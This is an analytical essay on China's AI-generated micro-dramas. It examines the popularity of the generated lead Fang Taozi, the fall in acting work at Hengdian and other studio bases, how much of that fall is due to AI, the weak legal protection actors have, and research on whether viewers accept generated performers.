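Most series draw far fewer views. Versatile Media, a company in Hangzhou, made a 12-episode fantasy in four or five days as a test, and CNA reports that it drew nearly 18 million plays on Hongguo. That is about 1.5 million an episode, roughly a fourteenth of the average for *The Laid-off Girl*.

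Live-action micro-dramas have had larger totals, such as the romance 《盛夏芬德拉》, which passed a billion plays on Hongguo in 2025. But live-action serials often have 60 to 100 episodes. Over 80 episodes, a billion plays would average 12.5 million each, compared with 21 million for Fang's series. The apps also differ, because people open Hongguo to watch dramas, whereas an episode on Douyin can start playing for someone who was looking at cooking videos.

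The number of views considered large for an AI drama has risen quickly. In November 2025, The Star's *AI rewrites China's drama scene* presented *Strange Mirror of Mountains and Seas*, an AI series with just over 50 million views, as part of a craze. By September 2026, AI-generated dramas on Douyin were together getting 250 million plays every 54 minutes, based on Lianhe Zaobao's figure.

### One series out of 220,000

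The same selection problem affects almost everything people have concluded from Fang. United Daily News counted 1,055 series that passed 100 million plays. They made up just under 0.5% of the AI dramas released in the first half of 2026, or closer to 0.9% using the lower count of releases. Lingua Sinica reports that 90% of AI dramas failed to draw audiences, though it doesn't define failure.

In six months, 1,055 AI-generated series reached 100 million plays. They aren't all equally popular, since a serial with 80 episodes can reach that total more easily than one with 12. But few if any of their leads became famous, so Fang's fame must be partly due to something other than the number of plays.

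Reporters wrote about Fang because her series had succeeded. Her success shows that a generated performer can become popular, but not how popular such performers usually become. Yaoke Media's two generated actors, whose everyday posts got almost no response, are equally relevant to that question.

If every series had the same one-in-210 chance of passing 100 million plays, a studio that released one a month would have about a 6% chance of a hit in its first year and would need to make about 145 series to have a 50% chance. Feifeifei's odds were surely better because her company's accounts already had more than ten million followers, so her result is an even poorer guide for a studio that starts with no followers.

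To find out how a typical AI-generated performer does, a researcher would have to choose the performers before knowing the results. For example, the sample could be every AI-generated lead who got her own account in June 2026. Their median following after six months would be more informative than Fang's.

### Why this series?

陈橙子 writes that the series came out with almost no advance promotion, which would make the work itself the main explanation for the views. But Feifeifei already had her company's audience and support from a Douyin programme. Her company also had a minority shareholder that manages online creators, although Lingua Sinica doesn't report that it promoted the series.

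电商在线 mostly credits the story and the realistic pictures. Fang gets ahead by learning English, exercising and running a social media account, which viewers could imagine doing themselves. No rich boss rescues her. The columnist also credits the characters' own accounts, which let viewers follow them between episodes.

Other viewers were interested in the clothes and tried to identify the brands, according to 陈橙子. Novelty must have helped too, since 鍾 describes commenters repeatedly asking "Is this really AI?" Some people liked Fang enough to copy her fringe and make-up.

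National publicity can't explain the first 200 million plays. The series already had nearly that many when the topic about the two AI actors reached the top of Weibo's trending list on 22 July. Its growth then slowed from about five million plays a day to about two million a day for the rest of the month. Novelty may still have attracted viewers earlier on Douyin, where people could be surprised by Fang without having read about her.

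These explanations overlap. An interesting story makes people watch for longer, for instance, and a feed usually recommends what people watch for longer. But they lead to different predictions, which Douyin could check against its own records:

| Main cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Story | Most people who finish the first episode go on to the last, and they stay for scenes without fashion |
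| Clothes | Viewers save and share the scenes with new outfits and search for the brands |
| Novelty | Later series that look just as real get fewer plays |
| Recommendation by the feed | Similar series do about as well when Douyin shows them to as many people |
| Fang herself | People search for her by name and watch her in an unrelated story |

The second season partly tested whether Fang's face was enough to satisfy viewers, because it kept the face and the makers but changed the plot. HK01 reported a poorer reception, which suggests that it wasn't. Yet total views on Douyin rose by about 70 million between 4 August and Sixth Tone's mid-August report, probably at least as fast as during the first season. Viewers may have watched the new episodes and disliked them, or the publicity may have sent newcomers back to the old ones. Separate totals for the two seasons would help show which happened.

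A better test is possible because Fang is generated. Feifeifei's team could remake the first episode with one of the two faces she rejected for the lead, keeping the script, clothes and camera positions as close as the tools allow. Douyin could then show each version to a random group of people who had never seen the series. Any large difference in how many finished the episode or followed the lead would come mostly from the face. With human actresses, a company would have to film everything twice, but here the second version would cost about as much as an ordinary episode, a little over 10,000 yuan.

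## Whether acting work in China has fallen, and how much is due to AI

China has no official count of the people who work in micro-dramas. The most detailed estimate covers 2025, when most series still had human actors. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University report by 张, 蒋 and colleagues, put direct employment that year at about 690,000 people. Indirect jobs, such as those in hotels and costume hire, brought the total to about 2.03 million.

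### What the 690,000 jobs were

About 450,000 of these people worked behind the camera, in jobs such as writing, directing, lighting and editing. Another 207,000 were extras and 32,000 were main actors, so acting made up about 35% of the direct jobs.

The researchers visited production bases, interviewed people in the business, compared sources and fed the results into a model, though the report doesn't list the model's assumptions. They didn't count the indirect jobs but estimated them with a multiplier. Earlier research on film and other cultural industries suggested that each direct job supports between 1.95 and 3 others, and they chose the lowest figure, which gives about 1.34 million indirect jobs. If direct employment halves, the same formula will halve the estimate of indirect jobs too, regardless of how many people the hotels actually employ.

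The 690,000 figure counts people rather than full-time jobs. According to the report, they worked a total of 36.85 million days, or about 53 days each over the year. That is equivalent to about 147,000 full-time workers at 250 days a year. An extra who filmed for a week probably counts the same as an editor who worked all year. This may be why the report's figures show 207,000 extras nationwide but only 4,000 to 5,000 active ones at Hengdian, which hosted roughly one production in nine.

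*China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026) cites an industry association's much lower estimate for the year before, 219,000 direct jobs in 2024. If both figures were right, employment would have tripled in a year when the market only doubled, so some of the increase may come from a change in how the jobs were estimated.

Days worked would measure any fall better than the number of extras. If every extra worked half as many days, the number of extras would stay the same but their income would halve.

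### Filming at Hengdian

Hengdian's records are unusually good because the company that runs its studios publishes a weekly list of crews. From July to September 2026, 82.5% fewer vertical-format crews started filming there than a year earlier, according to *竖屏剧组暴跌82.5%，15万群演“投喂”AI？* (2026). In the busiest week of August, 24 vertical crews were working, compared with 106 the year before, and at the end of October there were 18. The company stopped charging rent for more than 130 studios in July, but the number of crews did not recover.

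The more widely reported fall of "at least half" is harder to interpret. Yicai's *AI冲击下的横店* (刘, 2026) gives 4,016 vertical crews for all of 2025 and 1,499 for the first five months of 2026, which it says is down by at least half from the same months of 2025. That would mean Hengdian hosted at least 2,998 crews from January to May 2025 and at most 1,018 in the other seven months, or about 145 a month. But 106 crews were at work in one August week, and few shoots lasted more than ten days, so a month at that pace would have had more than 300.

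Hengdian averaged about 335 crews a month in 2025, or 1,673 over five months. It had 1,499 in the first five months of 2026, only 10% fewer. Huxiu's *从横店狂飙到好莱坞* (2026) dates the fall of at least half to the period after the Spring Festival in mid-February, which is more plausible given these totals. A very busy January probably kept the five-month total high, and the worst of the fall came later.

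By the summer, Hengdian had fewer crews than before the 2025 boom. It had about 1,190 crews in 2024, or 99 a month, and the total rose 237.5% to 4,016 in 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was average for that year, an 82.5% fall from that quarter left about 59 a month. A Xinmin Weekly reporter who visited that summer also found fewer crews than three years earlier.

Each crew also provides less work now. In October, the producer Li Kangsheng was finishing a costume drama after seven days of filming, on a budget of 1.1 million yuan. He said the same kind of drama would have taken at least eight days and cost 1.3 million the year before. If other shoots shortened by as much, filming days at Hengdian fell by about 85%. Another producer, Xiaowan, went from more than 120 projects in 2025 to fewer than 40 in 2026, and many of the 2026 projects cost less than 200,000 yuan.

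### Eight hundred calls for 10,000 actors

The L.A. Times reported, citing state media, that about 10,000 extras look for work at Hengdian each day and only about 800 get it. Unwire.hk's *AI 搶飯碗下 中國影視城變陣求生* (2026) attributes the 800 figure to the union at the Hengdian studios and describes it as the number of filming calls a day. But it compares that figure with the more than 140,000 actors on the union's register and concludes that over 130,000 are out of work.

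That conclusion is wrong. A manager at the studio company pointed out in November that the town has only about 220,000 residents. The register had 150,000 names by then, but it includes everyone who has signed up since 2003, and most of them left long ago. The manager put the number of active extras at about 10,000, while 张 and colleagues count about 8,000 active actors of all grades. The L.A. Times figure of 10,000 is probably the number of active extras, not the number who turn up each morning.

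If each call employs one person, 800 daily calls would give 10,000 people about two and a half days of work each a month. This roughly matches Sina Finance's *杨紫吐槽“横店坏马多”，背后真相更扎心* (闫, 2026), which reported in June that many extras were getting one job every ten days. Neither report gives the number of daily calls in 2025, so the figure of 800 shows that work is scarce but not how much it has fallen.

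Huxiu reports that Li Jiao'e, the extra who later rose to featured parts, worked on about four productions a month in 2025. In March 2026, according to Huxiu, she had no work until the end of the month, when she was hired for a leading platform's higher-budget micro-drama.

The actor Chen Yilong told the L.A. Times that many actors might have lost more than 60% of their work in 2026. His figure is lower than the fall in filming at Hengdian, but it is a guess about other people's work by one Beijing actor who has spent most of his career in film and television. It is useful only as a sign of how bad things look from his position.

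### Pay

Reports agree that pay has fallen but differ on what actors earned before. The table gives yuan per day.

| | 2025, according to 张 and colleagues | Before the fall, according to Unwire.hk | 2026, according to Unwire.hk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extras | 80 to 150 | 150 to 200 | 70 to 100 |
| Featured actors | 200 to 600 | 1,500 to 2,000 | 400 to 600 |

Extras' daily pay fell by about half if Unwire.hk's earlier figures are right, but by only about a quarter if the Peking University team's are, using the middle of each range. The two sources differ much more on featured actors, a grade above ordinary extras. By Unwire.hk's figures, their pay fell by more than 70%, but the reduced pay is still within the range the university team considered normal in 2025. Unwire.hk may have compared the best-paid featured actors of the boom with typical ones in 2026.

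The state broadcaster CCTV found that by July pay had fallen by more than 50% for leads and by more than 80% on average for mid-level actors, according to Global Times' *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*. Extras were earning less than 100 yuan a day. But CCTV also said that some extras who used to make up to 600 yuan a day now make half that, according to Hindustan Times' *Tourists star in personal microdramas in 'China's Hollywood'*. These are presumably a few well-paid extras.

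Leads' pay was unusually high before it fell. In November 2023, a lead earned about 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day, according to Xinmin Weekly. By 2025, one large production was paying 70,000. A top lead who earned 20,000 yuan a day in 2025 and now earns half that still earns far more than in 2023. Extras had no similar rise in pay.

Day rates also don't reflect longer hours or unpaid expenses. Chen Yuxi's rate rose from 800 yuan a day when she started in 2023 to 3,000 by the end of 2025, but she told Yicai that she had since cut it by a third, according to 鉅亨網's *AI短劇爆發！橫店演員剛走紅就無戲可拍* (2026). Some crews no longer pay her travel costs, and on one job she worked 27 hours for a single day's fee. If that fee was her reduced rate of 2,000 yuan, she earned about 74 yuan an hour, compared with 375 for an eight-hour day at her old rate.

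### Xi'an and Zhengzhou

Hengdian may not be typical, because it makes about 90% of China's costume micro-dramas. The Peking University team estimates that Zhengzhou and Xi'an each started 400 to 600 dramas a month in 2025, more than Hengdian's average. Neither city has comparable counts for 2026.

The available evidence also suggests that filming has fallen. Ma reports that one studio base in Xi'an usually had seven or eight crews filming at once during busy periods in 2025, but had two when Yicai visited in March. Managers in Zhengzhou told Yicai that half a day could pass without a crew appearing.

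Xi'an Fengxing, a production company that once filmed 106 live-action dramas in a month, had stopped nearly all live-action work by June and was making about 30 AI dramas a month instead. More than 100 of its staff had left. Such companies show that the fall reached beyond Hengdian, but they may not be typical, because reporters had good reason to seek out the hardest-hit ones.

### Ninety-five percent of titles

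Almost every article on the subject reports that AI made more than 95% of the 128,000 micro-dramas released in the first quarter of 2026. The figure comes from the China Netcasting Services Association, which counted about 122,000 "AI micro-dramas" (AI微短剧). Bong (2026), in *AI generated over 95% of China's new microdramas in Q1 2026*, explains that the term means titles generated entirely with AI, without cameras or live actors, so it excludes filmed series with a few AI effects.

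The 122,000 therefore had no actors on camera, but not all of them replaced actors with generated performers. Chinese platforms also release many animated AI comics (漫剧). These don't take screen roles from actors, though they may draw viewers away from live-action series. According to Huxiu, series with human-looking characters did not pass 70% of the AI dramas on Douyin until June.

Newspapers also gave two totals for AI dramas in the first half of the year, and the 122,000 is the lower. The higher, about 220,000, covers Douyin over the full six months, which explains most of the difference.

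More importantly, AI dramas' share of titles can rise to 95% without any actor losing a job. The 2025 total of about 33,000 micro-dramas averages 8,250 a quarter, nearly all live-action. The first row of the next table assumes that companies kept filming at that rate and the AI dramas were additional. The second row uses the association's totals, and the third assumes that live-action releases fell by half.

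| Live-action titles in a quarter | AI titles | AI share | Change in live action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,250 | 122,000 | 93.7% | none |
| 6,000 | 122,000 | 95.3% | down 27% |
| 4,125 | 122,000 | 96.7% | down 50% |

Most of the 122,000 dramas did not replace live-action ones. Yicai's *12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了* (2026) reports that Douyin gained 1,000 AI dramas and comics in October 2025 and 50,000 in March 2026, far more than the number of live-action dramas they could have replaced.

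The broadcasting regulator's figures for January to August, which Yicai also reported, are even less informative about jobs. If exactly 90% of the 430,000 titles were AI-made, 43,000 were live-action, more than in the whole of 2025. The AI share would have to be about 95% for these figures to show any fall in live action.

Direct counts of live-action releases are more useful. According to Yicai, the research firm DataEye counted 5,161 new live-action dramas on Douyin in February, a little over 2,800 in May and between 1,000 and 2,000 in June, a fall of at least 61% from February to June. DataEye's February number is nearly as large as the association's live-action total for the whole quarter, so the two must count differently, but the timing of the fall is probably reliable. Liu Zun, who runs DataEye's research, said some dramas released in April and May had been filmed earlier and held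 in stock, which is why releases fell later than filming did.

### What else happened in early 2026

Some acting work clearly went to AI. Xu Peng's company, for example, moved existing scripts to AI, using AI performers instead of actors. Other lost work is harder to classify. A few live-action crews approached Xu in the following months, but he told Xinmin Weekly that he turned them down because their budgets and schedules were so tight that he doubted the results.

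AI's share of the total fall is much less certain, because several things changed within a few weeks. Seedance 2.0 came out in February, and in early March news spread that Hongguo had paused many live-action projects and cancelled guaranteed payments. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin's parent group, replied that the company was only adjusting the guarantees and would keep investing in live action.

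Producers who lost a guarantee had a reason to stop filming even if they knew nothing about Seedance. But AI probably influenced Hongguo's decision, because a platform that can fill its app with cheap AI dramas has less need to guarantee the cost of filmed ones. If ByteDance cut the payments for that reason, the resulting job losses count as an effect of AI, even where no AI drama replaced a particular live-action one.

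Wang Jingyi, the producer who had no dramas to film in May, saw work improve in June when Hongguo introduced a plan to support a thousand titles. The AI models had not become worse since May, so the improvement shows how much the payments matter. But the crew counts for the third quarter suggest that the improvement was small or short-lived.

Micro-drama production has also fallen in Los Angeles, where companies used to start 30 to 40 a month for viewers outside China and now start about eight, according to Huxiu. Hongguo's guarantees for the Chinese market presumably didn't pay for those productions, so the end of those guarantees can't explain the fall of more than 70% there. But Chinese companies own many of the overseas apps and may have cut spending everywhere at once.

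There were also too many micro-dramas. The business news site Ebrun found that more than 60% of live-action crews had stopped work after the Spring Festival. According to Bong, Ebrun called AI "not the direct killer, but the last straw", after a glut of titles and the loss of platform subsidies. Pan Wei, a Shanghai producer, told Xinmin Weekly that the fall isn't all due to AI and that no industry can grow forever.

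A glut of dramas explains why growth ended, but it explains less well a drop below the 2024 level. AI also partly caused the glut. The live-action director Jiang Yichen told Yicai that in 2025 almost any drama could reach a popularity score of 40 million on Hongguo, roughly what a medium-budget production needs to recover its cost. In 2026, live-action dramas struggle to reach that score, and they now share their viewers with tens of thousands of new AI titles a month.

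Weaker advertising mainly affects longer television series. Only 12 of the 63 Chinese series released in the first quarter had steady advertising through every episode, according to third-party figures that AI价值官 cites. The columnist argues that AI isn't replacing traditional drama, because the missing advertisers haven't moved to AI productions. But producers can switch to AI to save money even if advertisers don't follow them. Yicai reports that the long-video platforms have set aside hundreds of millions of yuan for AI content, money that once went to film crews.

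Actors in long series were already losing work before 2026. 张 and colleagues describe crew members who moved to micro-dramas as the market for long series shrank. When micro-drama jobs disappeared too, more people competed for the remaining work, which would push pay down even without AI. Yin Jiaxuan, the actor who now works at tourist attractions, told Jiang that investment across film and television had fallen and that AI had added to the pressure.

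Chen Yilong's explanation, that viewers have moved to shorter videos, fits his own career in film and television, but it can't explain the fall in acting work in micro-dramas. Users spent 120.5 minutes a day on micro-drama apps in August 2025, up from 95.7 in January, and the move to shorter videos created most of the jobs that have since disappeared.

AI is probably the largest cause of the fall in live-action micro-dramas after February, if its effect includes the money that platforms moved because of it. Acting work in long series began to decline too early for AI to have started the decline.

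### How to separate AI from the other causes

Comparing genres would give a better estimate. In the spring of 2026, AI was better at fantasy, immortals and suspense than at quiet family scenes. Hongguo's payment changes and the glut presumably affected both kinds of drama. So if AI caused much of the fall, live-action fantasy should have fallen further than live-action family drama after Seedance 2.0 came out.

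Suppose companies started 100 live-action fantasy dramas in the spring of 2025 and 15 in the spring of 2026, while family dramas fell from 100 to 40. If only the causes common to both genres had acted, fantasy would also have fallen to about 40. AI's advantage in fantasy would then account for the further drop from 40 to 15, which is 25 of the 85 lost productions.

Comparing fantasy with family dramas would give only a minimum for AI's effect, because it removes AI's effects on family dramas along with the causes common to both genres. AI also replaced some filmed family dramas, and viewers who watch generated fantasy have less time for filmed family stories. The comparison would also be misleading if fantasy, with its costly sets, suffers more than other genres whenever money is short. Researchers could check this by looking at a downturn that came before the new AI models.

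They would have to count filming starts rather than releases, because releases come months later and reviewers reject many AI dramas. Qin Zijian, who works at a company that switched to AI in March, told Xinmin Weekly that nearly 70% of its AI dramas from March and April had failed review. The comparison would also work best for March to May, because in June *The Laid-off Girl* showed that AI could be used to tell a realistic story, and Hongguo's new plan began to favour particular subjects.

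Hengdian alone has too few productions to break down by genre. Fantasy made up about 11% of micro-dramas in 2025 and family stories about 6%, so at 59 starts a month, Hengdian would have only three or four family dramas. National figures would be large enough, since China was producing more than 3,000 dramas a month in 2025. Platforms already record the genre of each one.

Economists have used this method for other creative work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied job advertisements on a large freelancing website. They compared writing and programming, which ChatGPT can do, with jobs that depend more on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and programming had fallen by 21% relative to those for the more manual jobs. The arrival of image generators reduced advertisements for image-making by 17%.

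Those falls are much smaller than the one at Hengdian. But freelance clients each decided for themselves whether to use a new tool, while a single company owns Hongguo, Douyin and Seedance and can change the budgets of hundreds of producers in a week.

### Why labour law does little for actors

Chinese law gives employees some protection when AI takes over their work. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a map-data worker whose employer had automated the job and ended the contract. The employer argued that circumstances had changed so much that it could no longer keep to the contract, which is a legal ground for dismissal. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice.

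The ruling doesn't forbid layoffs after automation. The Labour Contract Law lets a company make large staff cuts after a major technical change if it has tried to amend employees' contracts and still has too many people. It must consult the staff, inform the labour authorities and pay compensation. Employees of a company like Xi'an Fengxing could therefore ask whether it followed these steps when more than 100 people left.

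Wang Benzhi would have a weaker claim. Ma reports that Wang had accepted a job as a production manager and was due to start after the Spring Festival. The company kept postponing the date, then told him that it was moving entirely to AI and no longer needed him. Under the Labour Contract Law, employment begins on the first day of work, and Wang never started, so he could hardly claim unfair dismissal. He might recover some costs under the Civil Code.

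Most actors are in an even weaker position. 张 and colleagues describe micro-drama work as project-based, with people moving constantly between crews under loose employment relationships. A producer who generates the next series with AI doesn't have to dismiss the previous cast, because their jobs ended with the last shoot. Actors can sue a producer who cancels a signed contract for a particular role, but not one who never offers them a role.

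The Peking University team recommends standard contracts, pay guidelines, a way to settle disputes and social insurance that carries over between projects. These would help with problems such as Chen Yuxi's 27-hour day, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to hire her, and they wouldn't have helped Xu Peng, whose company had said only that it hoped he would come back.

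## Whether viewers accept a performer they know is generated

Producers who replace actors with AI are counting on viewers to keep watching. Fang's popularity suggests that many will, but people use "accept" for several different reactions. A viewer might not notice that Fang is generated, or might know and tolerate it. A viewer might also become attached to her and hope that she and Zhou stay together, or prefer her to a human actress in the same part.

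A company that makes cheap serials in bulk only needs viewers to tolerate a generated performer. To create a star, a company needs viewers to grow attached to the character, since few people follow the daily life of a character they merely put up with. Human actors would be hurt most if viewers preferred generated performers, because producers would then have a reason to use generated leads even at the same cost.

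### Do viewers notice?

ETtoday reported that many viewers of the AI micro-dramas released around March 2026 said they would hardly have realised the characters were generated if nobody had told them. The actress Ai Ling looked more closely and saw unnatural movements and changes of expression. Praise from people who didn't notice is weak evidence of how they would feel about a performer they knew was generated.

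Fang's viewers had more warning, because her posts carry an "AI-generated" label below the caption. 鍾 writes that without it, she would look like any other blogger. The commenters who asked whether she was really AI had evidently read the label or heard about her elsewhere. But a label doesn't guarantee that everyone knows. When *PaperTok* (2026) asked 100 people whether knowing that AI had made the science videos they watched affected their opinion, four answered that they hadn't known. People scrolling through Douyin probably pay less attention than study participants.

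People who suspect AI also watch differently. *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* reports an eye-tracking study in which 40 people watched 80 videos of physical scenes, some real and some generated. Participants who knew that some might be AI looked around the picture more and rested less on any one area, apparently searching for mistakes. Their gaze differed according to whether they believed a video was real or generated, but didn't differ reliably according to whether it actually was. People may watch faces differently, but if the result carries over to drama, a viewer who has read the label is more likely to spot a fault in Fang's face than one who is absorbed in the story.

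A problem with detection tests is that they give participants a reason to look for faults, which people don't have when they're just watching a serial. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants watched 36 clips and had to say after each one whether it was real or AI-generated.

### What a label does

The closest controlled studies cover labelled images, informational videos and virtual influencers. Judging acting in a drama is different, so these studies give only a rough idea of how an AI label affects viewers' response to Fang.

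*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which some respondents saw a social media post with an AI-generated image and a label, and others saw a post without the label. Those who saw the label were less inclined to "like" the post, by 0.17 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.09 in the other. These differences would put the average person who saw the label at about the 43rd and 46th percentiles, respectively, of those who didn't. Belief in what the image implied fell further, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Viewers of a drama don't have to believe that it happened, so the smaller effect on liking is the better guide to whether they accept a generated performer.

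Those respondents only predicted what they would do. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined actual engagement on TikTok and found no statistically significant difference between labelled and unlabelled AI content. But creators had nearly always chosen whether to label their own videos, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two other studies, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, in which engagement declined for labelled content. A label probably makes a video somewhat less appealing, but not enough to stop a popular one from spreading.

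One American experiment is a little closer to acting because people commented on a voice. *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* divided 500 people into four groups and told them different things about who or what had made a video on vaping. Of those told AI had made it, 17% called the voice monotone, compared with 8% of those told a human had. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 40 comparisons, but the researchers sorted the comments into 20 themes, so one such gap isn't surprising. Similar shares of the two groups, 8% and 10%, called the video genuine.

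Flat delivery is also a common complaint about Chinese AI dramas. If the American result is real, part of that complaint comes from what viewers expect to hear, so a better synthetic voice won't remove all of it.

Professionals may react more strongly than the public. In *PaperTok*, 55 of the 100 ordinary viewers said that the use of AI made no difference to their opinion, and 36 trusted the videos less. Of the 18 researchers who answered the same question, 12 trusted them less. That sample is small, and trust matters more in science than in a serial about a model. Still, reporters often ask actors and directors how audiences will feel about generated performers, and their answers may be unreliable.

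### Chinese viewers and toleration

In April, AFPBB News' *中国 視聴者の6割以上 AI生成のドラマは「時に不自然」* reported on a survey of 1,334 people about AI dramas by China Youth Daily's survey centre and a questionnaire website. About three-quarters had watched one. Of these viewers, 65.1% found the dramas ordinary, enjoyable enough but sometimes unnatural. Another 26.5% thought them excellent, with nothing odd about them, and 8.4% couldn't accept them at all.

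On these figures, more than nine in ten viewers at least tolerated AI drama. The true share is probably lower, because people who dislike the idea are less likely to have watched any and so to have been counted.

Yet 89.2% of all respondents found something unnatural or inappropriate in AI acting, which leaves about 144 people with no complaint. About 267 had said that nothing felt odd, so at least 123 of them, nearly half, found a fault when asked specifically about acting. They probably enjoyed the dramas and hadn't thought much about the acting until then, which fits the argument that people watch cheap serials mainly for the plot.

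Some complaints are easier for makers to address than others. Blank expressions bothered 49.4% and flat delivery 42.3%, and newer models may fix both. But 26.4% had ethical objections and couldn't identify with a "virtual character", and some of them might feel the same even if the image were perfect.

The marketing-data company Minglue ran a second survey in February, asking 1,000 people about micro-dramas for its *2026中国AI短剧行业发展与受众洞察报告* (2026). Nearly 90% thought AI had good prospects in the format. Respondents most favoured using it to suggest stories, add effects and design settings, but having generated characters act out the drama was among the three least popular uses.

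Only 43.6% of Minglue's AI-drama viewers had seen a series with human-looking characters in the past month, while 57.7% had seen 2D animation. Minglue doesn't give the sample size, but every percentage for that question matches a whole number of people out of 78. If that was the sample, 34 people had watched the kind of drama in which Fang appears.

### Two complaints about AI faces

By the end of June, less than three weeks after *The Laid-off Girl* came out, dislike of AI faces was a trending topic in China. China Youth Daily's arts account recalled that when AI actors first appeared, the public had marvelled at how lifelike they were. In July some people on social media said the faces made them feel sick, according to HK01's *內地短劇「AI臉」氾濫引觀眾不適*.

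Commentators attributed the disgust to the uncanny valley, an idea that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. People like a robot or other artificial figure more as it looks more human, but their liking drops sharply when it looks almost human, because small faults in the eyes or expression make it unpleasant. They should like it again once the faults are too small to notice. About a quarter of the people in Minglue's survey named this not-quite-human look as a concern.

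Zhang Hui, a medical psychologist at Capital Medical University in Beijing, thinks the problem is movement. According to United Daily News's *看了就討厭！陸短劇「AI臉」引觀眾反彈*, he said that AI can produce attractive features but struggles with the signals of living motion that human vision is very sensitive to. A generated face can shed tears without the bodily changes that go with grief. Zhang was explaining other people's comments, and nobody had measured those viewers' reactions.

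Pores and acne marks make Fang's face look more human when it is still. If the uncanny valley account is right, stiff movement should then be more unsettling than it would be with plastic skin, because viewers expect more of a realistic face. Many viewers nevertheless found Fang convincing, so either she moved well enough or the uncanny valley was only part of what people disliked about other AI faces. 每日经济新闻's *出道30天吸粉40万，AI短剧女主方桃子爆火，60秒广告报价超25万元* (2026) reported that some viewers did find her eerie.

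The other complaint was that all the faces looked alike, with large eyes, a high nose, a pointed chin and pale skin. Seeing the same face in every serial can bore viewers even when it looks human. The AI director Mo Zheng explained in World Journal's *AI短劇 為何滿屏共用一張臉* that a model tends to draw this face when someone asks only for a beautiful woman in a café. A distinctive character needs a set of reference pictures, each of which takes five to ten minutes to make and check, and many producers don't bother.

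Feifeifei made the effort to set Fang apart, so even viewers who still saw something odd in her expressions did not complain of sameness. Any producer can copy that part of her success with a few hours' work.

### Attachment to someone who isn't there

Media researchers use the term "parasocial relationship" for a one-sided bond, such as the closeness a viewer feels to a newsreader or singer who doesn't know the viewer exists. *From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention* traces the feeling to conversational cues and repeated contact, which imitate an exchange between two people. Fang's account provides both. It frequently posts clips of breakfast and exercise and, according to NOWnews, replies to fans in the comments.

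*How Users Perceive and Respond to Digital Humans*, a review of earlier research, found that people formed bonds with virtual influencers even when they knew the influencers were artificial. In *When parasocial relationships meet food technology neophobia*, people who thought a virtual influencer was more authentic and more open about herself also reported a stronger bond. The study measured these feelings at the same time, so it can't show whether openness creates the bond or whether followers who already like an influencer judge her more kindly.

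Fang's fans behave as this research would predict. They make fan edits and discuss her relationships, Li reported, and they press her for the next episode. A saying that Shangnan is full of girls like Taozi inspired many fan works, according to 电商在线. One commenter quoted in VietTimes' *Nữ diễn viên AI hút 400.000 người theo dõi* loved her romance with Zhou and hoped for a happy ending. The commenter also thought Fang resembled Lu Xiaoyu and Zhao Jinmai, two Chinese actresses with a sweet, innocent image, so some of her charm may come from viewers' existing affection for human performers.

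It is less clear what these fans are attached to. People grieve for characters in novels, and fans of a couple in a filmed drama often care more about the characters than about the actors. With a human lead, a viewer can like the character, the actress or both. Fang has no actress behind her, so affection for the character can't extend to a real performer.

Fang's fandom is therefore arguably nothing new. But if viewers can become this fond of a character nobody plays, some of their affection for human leads is probably affection for the characters they play. Actors who rely on a following for protection should worry more about that than about how many fans Fang has.

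Nobody has counted how many of Fang's viewers are attached in this way. A few thousand enthusiasts can produce many edits, while people who enjoyed the series and forgot it don't comment. The cultural researcher Zhang Peng told Li that AI stars will have to form real emotional connections and keep their appeal over time. Fang had been famous for only a few weeks when he spoke.

### The second season

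HK01 reported that viewers of the second season objected that Fang's easy generosity to a relative she hardly knew didn't fit her character in the first. They also thought the pictures looked more artificial and suspected that the makers had let standards slip.

No one can tell from the season how much of the disappointment came from the writing and how much from the performer, because both changed at once. The two also affect each other, since a viewer who doesn't believe a character's decision has time to study the character's face, and a stiff face makes the decision even harder to believe.

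The audience had changed as well. In June, many people came across Fang in their feeds and were surprised to learn that she was AI. By August the press had reported this widely, and newcomers came to see the famous AI actress. If the eye-tracking result holds for drama, they would have found more faults than the June viewers did, even if the pictures were identical. Fang's first advertisement had also appeared the day before the season began, and it annoyed some viewers for reasons unrelated to the acting.

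Researchers could test the visuals and the plot separately, and fairly cheaply, with people who had never seen the series. One group would rate the faces in short, silent, unlabeled clips from both seasons, shown in random order. Another would read summaries of both plots and judge whether the heroine's choices made sense. If only the second season's summaries scored badly, the writing would be the likelier cause.

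The complaint that Fang acted out of character does suggest attachment. People make it only when they have a firm idea of who someone is, and seldom about a character they barely tolerate. Fans of filmed serials make it too, but they usually blame the writers and can wait for the actress to appear in something better. Because Feifeifei refuses to treat Fang as an actor with separate roles, her fans have no other role to wait for, and a bad script damages her as well as the series.

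Kazinform's count showed Fang's following still growing later in August, so the damage wasn't immediate. People can dislike a season and keep following its heroine, at least for a few weeks.

### Would anyone rather watch her?

Some viewers said Fang looked more real than human actors whose skin is heavily smoothed in dramas. No clearer preference for her over human actors appears in the case, and these viewers were responding to natural-looking skin, which a filmed drama could also show if its makers used less smoothing. NOWnews also saw her popularity as a reaction against human stars with formulaic acting and too much publicity. An unknown human actor could benefit from that irritation as easily as Fang did.

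In 每日经济新闻's report, some commenters thought AI would soon replace actors, while others still couldn't get used to AI faces and found filmed dramas better made. In a survey by the National Research Group with the Hollywood trade site TheWrap, 56% said AI actors would never be as good as human ones and 7% said they already were. Those answers don't show whether people would watch AI actors, since plenty of people watch acting they don't rate highly.

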